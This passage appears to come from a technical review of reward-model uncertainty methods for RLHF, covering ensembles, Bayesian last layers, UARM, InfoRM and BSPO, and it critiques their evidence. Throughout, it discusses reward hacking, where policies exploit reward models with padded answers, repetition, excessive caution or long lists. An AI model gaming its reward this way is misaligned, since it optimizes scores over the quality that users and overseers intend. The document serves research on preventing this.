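For example, suppose z has two entries, λ = 1, and in each of 99 comparisons the answers differ by 1 in the first entry and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An answer with z = (1, 0) has u = 0.1, and one with z = (0, 1) has u = 1, so the estimated uncertainty is ten times as large for the feature that no comparison has tested.

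The same example shows that putting a range around each answer's score separately can make a comparison look more uncertain than it is. Answers with z = (1, 1) and z = (0, 1) both have u of about 1, so their ranges overlap heavily. But they differ only in the first entry, and the uncertainty of that difference is just 0.1, because the uncertain part of the two scores is the same and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

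The formula also contains no labels, so a hundred comparisons in which people chose a confident falsehood shrink u as much as a hundred careful ones. The exact version weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, but *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting the weights to save computation. Because these weights never exceed a quarter, the simplified u is at most half the exact value where data are plentiful, unless the developer rescales it.

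A reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer learns both from human comparisons. When people disagree about which of two similar answers is better, a larger variance fits their choices better because it pulls the predicted probability toward 50%. More data makes this variance more accurate but not smaller. The variance can also be small for an answer unlike anything in the training data, so it offers little protection when optimization leads to answers the model scores wrongly.

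### Early evidence from ensembles

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, checked whether an ensemble's uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong. They built each ensemble member by adding a new, randomly initialized scoring head to a pretrained language model and fine-tuning the whole network on comparisons of Reddit summaries. For most of their ensembles, they trained each member on its own random half of the comparisons.

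When a human judge's choice differs from a reward model's prediction, the model may be wrong or the judge may just be unusual. Gleave and Irving therefore used a reward model trained on all the data as a gold model and drew new labels from its probabilities. For each test pair, they could then compare the variance of the ensemble members' predictions with the ensemble's actual error, measured as the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities.

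The rank correlation between error and uncertainty was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, uncertainty accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error ranks. The correlation rose slowly with the number of members and with model size, which ranged from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of members might be enough, which would be impractical for large models.

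The ensemble's probabilities were still well calibrated, but calibration is a much weaker requirement. A model that predicts 65% for every pair and is right 65% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its probabilities don't distinguish its good predictions from its bad ones.

The weak correlation helps explain why Gleave and Irving gained nothing by using uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label. Choosing them by a single model's probabilities didn't help either, perhaps because people often disagree on the pairs closest to 50%, so labeling those pairs improves the model little. The experiments covered only summarization, and none of the summaries came from a policy optimized against these reward models.

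### Four estimators compared

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four estimators of epistemic uncertainty: 20 scoring heads, 8 adapters, 20 dropout samples and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench. They started from either general Qwen 3 language models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) or Skywork-Reward-V2 models (0.6 to 8 billion), which had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. Adapters and dropout need more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

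They call a prediction confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap. If a is the overall accuracy, T the share of pairs on which the model is confident and right, and F the share on which it is confident and wrong, the ranking score is

T/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − F/((1 − a) + 0.2a).

The table applies this to three invented models that are all 80% accurate.

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
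|---|---|---|---|
| Always confident | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Never confident | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Confident mostly when right | 60% | 5% | 0.58 |

The researchers also measured the calibration of the predicted probabilities and of the upper and lower limits. The test of the limits penalizes a limit only when the observed frequency lies beyond it, so a model can easily pass by giving very wide ranges. A good result on this test means little unless the ranking score is also good.

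Of the estimators, the Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but using several scoring heads worked better when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The model's size and starting point affected results most. Methods that leave the network frozen improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general language model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which retrain the network and so depend less on its original internal states.

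Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, the share of confident errors fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. Expected calibration error mostly stayed below 10%, and the corresponding error for the limits mostly stayed below 4%. The main exception was a set of scoring heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose limits became much less reliable.

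The practical advice is to start from a good reward model, which the researchers think would have benefited most earlier studies. But a Bayesian last layer uses the network's internal states without changing them. If earlier training led the network to represent a fabricated citation the same way as a real one, the internal state z is the same for both, and the uncertainty estimate u can't reflect the difference.

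*RewardUQ* trained no policy, to study the uncertainty estimates without the noise of reinforcement learning. Its results therefore show which estimators give higher uncertainty when they are wrong on RewardBench's fixed answers, but not which would help a policy in training.

### Giving uncertain answers less weight

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. One badly overrated answer can distort the advantages of the whole group. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip, and the four answers have a mean reward of 9. A helpful answer scores 8 and a padded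 one scores 20. Their advantages are −0.15 and 1.66, so training discourages the helpful answer and encourages the padded one.

The method, UARM, predicts several quantiles of the rating an answer would receive, such as the value that 10% of ratings would fall below. The median serves as the reward. A held-out set of ratings determines how wide the range must be to contain, for example, 90% of them. UARM then converts the width into a noise variance n² and subtracts the group's average noise from the variance of its rewards to get the "signal" variance s². The new advantage is

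[s²/(s² + n²)] · (r − group mean)/s.

We can apply this to the example with invented noise variances of 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the other three. Subtracting the average noise variance from the rewards' variance of about 44 leaves about 18 for the signal. The padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, but the helpful answer's also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the inflated score still counts fully toward the group mean. If the padded answer's noise variance were 200, the average noise variance would exceed the variance of the rewards, and the policy would learn almost nothing from any of the four answers.

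Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they train no policy in their experiments. They compare predictions with the existing ratings in three fixed datasets and leave trials in online training to future work. For each method, they select the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that the method's predictions explain in that half. The baseline uses a random half of the answers.

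| Dataset | Random half | Deep ensemble | Best rival | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM clearly outperforms the ensemble, but its R² is only 0.016 to 0.030 higher than that of the next-best method. The comparison is also imperfect because each method selects a different half of the data, and R² depends partly on how much the ratings vary within that half.

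The paper proves that the ranges contain the true rating as often as intended if new answers come from the same source as the held-out ratings. Optimization breaks this condition. The widths of the ranges come from the spread of ratings in the training data, so they mostly measure noise, and training does not force them to widen for unfamiliar answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the ranges less reliable.

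### Penalizing distance from familiar answers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested a penalty during reinforcement learning. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a vector s with random noise added. Its training loss increases with the amount of information s carries, so training favors keeping only what helps predict people's choices. This design is called an information bottleneck.

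The researchers then collect the vectors for the starting policy's answers and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance,

√((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ)),

which measures how unusual an answer is, taking into account how much ordinary answers vary. If ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, moving 2 units gives a distance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the other.

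The formula resembles the Bayesian u, but H summarizes the reward model's training comparisons and Σ summarizes the starting policy's answers. The distance penalty therefore measures distance from the starting policy rather than from the reward model's training data, the same weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues noted in the KL penalty.

Miao and colleagues trained four language models with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders. All policies in the table were trained with InfoRM as the reward model, to isolate the effect of the distance penalty. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy with the penalty won, then the percentage it lost. The rest were ties.

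| Language model | Helpful, against no penalty | Harmless, against no penalty | Helpful, against KL penalty | Harmless, against KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 – 24.2 | 39.2 – 16.3 | 57.0 – 13.0 | 30.0 – 24.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5 – 19.4 | 42.0 – 20.3 | 50.7 – 15.9 | 33.3 – 27.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.5 – 28.1 | 34.8 – 19.6 | 51.2 – 17.0 | 31.6 – 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 – 20.8 | 43.6 – 17.9 | 62.4 – 16.8 | 32.0 – 26.0 |

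The distance penalty helped consistently on harmlessness prompts, where policies trained with InfoRM alone still got worse late in training. On helpfulness prompts, it usually did only slightly better than no penalty, but it did much better than the KL penalty, which kept the policy from improving much. This is good evidence that caution can block real improvements, though the size of the gap between the two penalties must also depend on the strength chosen for each.

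Much of the method's advantage over other reward models comes from InfoRM itself. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2, InfoRM won 44.0% of comparisons and lost 17.7% against an ensemble that takes the minimum score. Adding the distance penalty raised wins only to 45.5% and lowered losses only to 16.7%. InfoRM was also 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate than an ordinary reward model on RewardBench, but only 0.4 to 1.2 points more accurate on RM-Bench.

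Miao and colleagues also use the distance to detect reward hacking. They count the answers so far from the mean that fewer than 1% of ordinary answers should lie beyond them, and the count rose sharply when reward hacking began. GPT-4 had identified the hacked answers by looking for known patterns, such as excessive caution and repetition. The agreement between the two methods is useful evidence that the count detects those patterns, but it can't show whether the count would detect a flaw that GPT-4, like the reward model, rates highly.

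### Staying within the training data's vocabulary of moves

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* defines unfamiliarity one token at a time. The reward model keeps its next-token prediction layer, which trains on the answers in the comparisons while the model learns to score them. A token is "unsupported" if this layer gives it zero probability given the preceding text. Language models almost never predict exactly zero, so in practice a developer needs a probability cutoff.

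The proxy was less reliable on answers that contained unsupported tokens. When policy answers were paired with answers from the starting policy, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs if the answers contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% if they contained unsupported ones. The share of answers with unsupported tokens grew during ordinary training.

The BSPO method changes the value function, the part of PPO that predicts how much reward will follow from the text so far. It gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves other tokens' values unchanged. An ensemble's variance penalty, in contrast, also lowers the scores of familiar answers whenever the ensemble's members disagree about them.

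A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the policies, which were trained on proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The baselines were PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with one, PPO with a capped proxy reward, and two cautious ensembles of four reward models. With most baselines, the gold score eventually fell. With BSPO, it kept rising for all three proxy sizes and reached the highest level of any method. It also kept rising at KL divergences where the gold score of policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had already begun to fall.

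The researchers prove that BSPO improves the policy until it earns the highest proxy reward possible using only supported tokens. The proof doesn't cover the reward model's errors on familiar kinds of answer. For example, BSPO would probably treat the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments as supported and let a policy produce as many as would maximize the proxy reward. The researchers also point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no familiar answers.

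### One formula behind several penalties

Hahami and colleagues derive the ensemble rules from a single principle. Suppose the reward for an answer is uncertain and has a distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)].

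The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each possible reward by e^(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts weight toward low rewards. Substituting this choice gives

r̃ = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β) under p).

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing p much, so r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst case, so r̃ approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean m and variance u², r̃ is exactly m − u²/(2β), which is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used with a freely chosen strength.

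Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy as β, so that there is no extra setting to tune. They note that the two quantities have different roles and need not be equal. In the example below, eight of ten ensemble members score an answer 3 and two score it −1, which gives a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 2.56.

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
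| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.60 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives a score far below the lowest of the ten members' scores, so no weighted average of them could produce it. Small ensembles make this problem worse. With five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%, and at β = 0.1 the penalty multiplies that estimate by five. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. They ran no experiments, so the recommendation is untested.

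For a Bayesian last layer, the formula subtracts zᵀH⁻¹z/(2β), a squared distance, while Miao and colleagues subtract an unsquared distance. The squared penalty is smaller for slightly unusual answers and much larger for very unusual ones.

Hahami and colleagues show that another standard derivation, which averages over the possible rewards instead of assuming an adversary, gives the same formula with the signs reversed. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the result is m + u²/(2β), so uncertain answers earn a bonus. Subtracting a penalty therefore doesn't follow from uncertainty alone, but reflects a judgment that optimization will mostly find answers whose scores are too high.

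### When the estimate or the caution fails

An uncertainty penalty can't correct an error that the uncertainty estimate fails to flag. This can happen when all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, or when LeVine and colleagues' energy score classes an overrated answer as familiar. A single network's internal representation of a strange answer can also be close to its representations of familiar ones.

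The penalty can also make the policy avoid better answers. Suppose a familiar answer scores 2 with u = 0.2, and a new kind of answer scores 3 with u = 1. With β = 0.1, the variance penalty reduces the scores to 1.8 and −2, and the policy avoids the new answer even if its true quality is 3. A few human labels would show whether such answers are better, but people can't label them if the policy never writes them.

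Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution early in training can increase reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three strengths of the KL constraint, then continued with reinforcement learning against the mean score of three small reward models. The reward models were trained on UltraFeedback's chat data, but the reinforcement learning used school mathematics problems, with the share of correct answers as the true score. The researchers divided the proxy and true scores by their starting values and added up the amount by which the proxy exceeded the true score. The total was 31.1 with the loosest constraint, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strictest.

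This is weak evidence for such a general claim. Three numbers fall in a given order by chance one time in six, so the paper's statement that the trend is significant at the 5% level can't be right. The run with the strictest DPO setting also had the strictest KL penalty in later training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the DPO setting.

The measure of damage is a bigger problem. Its total ignores periods when the proxy was behind the true score, which made up most of the training. Reward hacking would produce the opposite pattern. In the run with the loosest constraint, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the formula divided by a starting accuracy close to zero.

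The evidence doesn't support the proposed explanation either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a strict constraint makes the policy's answers less varied, but the derivation in their appendix shows the opposite, and the measured variety was nearly the same in all three settings.

As the constraint became stricter, the policy's answers moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data, with the average cosine distance falling from about 0.175 to 0.163, but disagreement among the three reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09. This matters for choosing an uncertainty estimate because a penalty on distance and a penalty on disagreement would have ranked these policies in opposite orders. With only three settings, however, the opposing trends may be chance.
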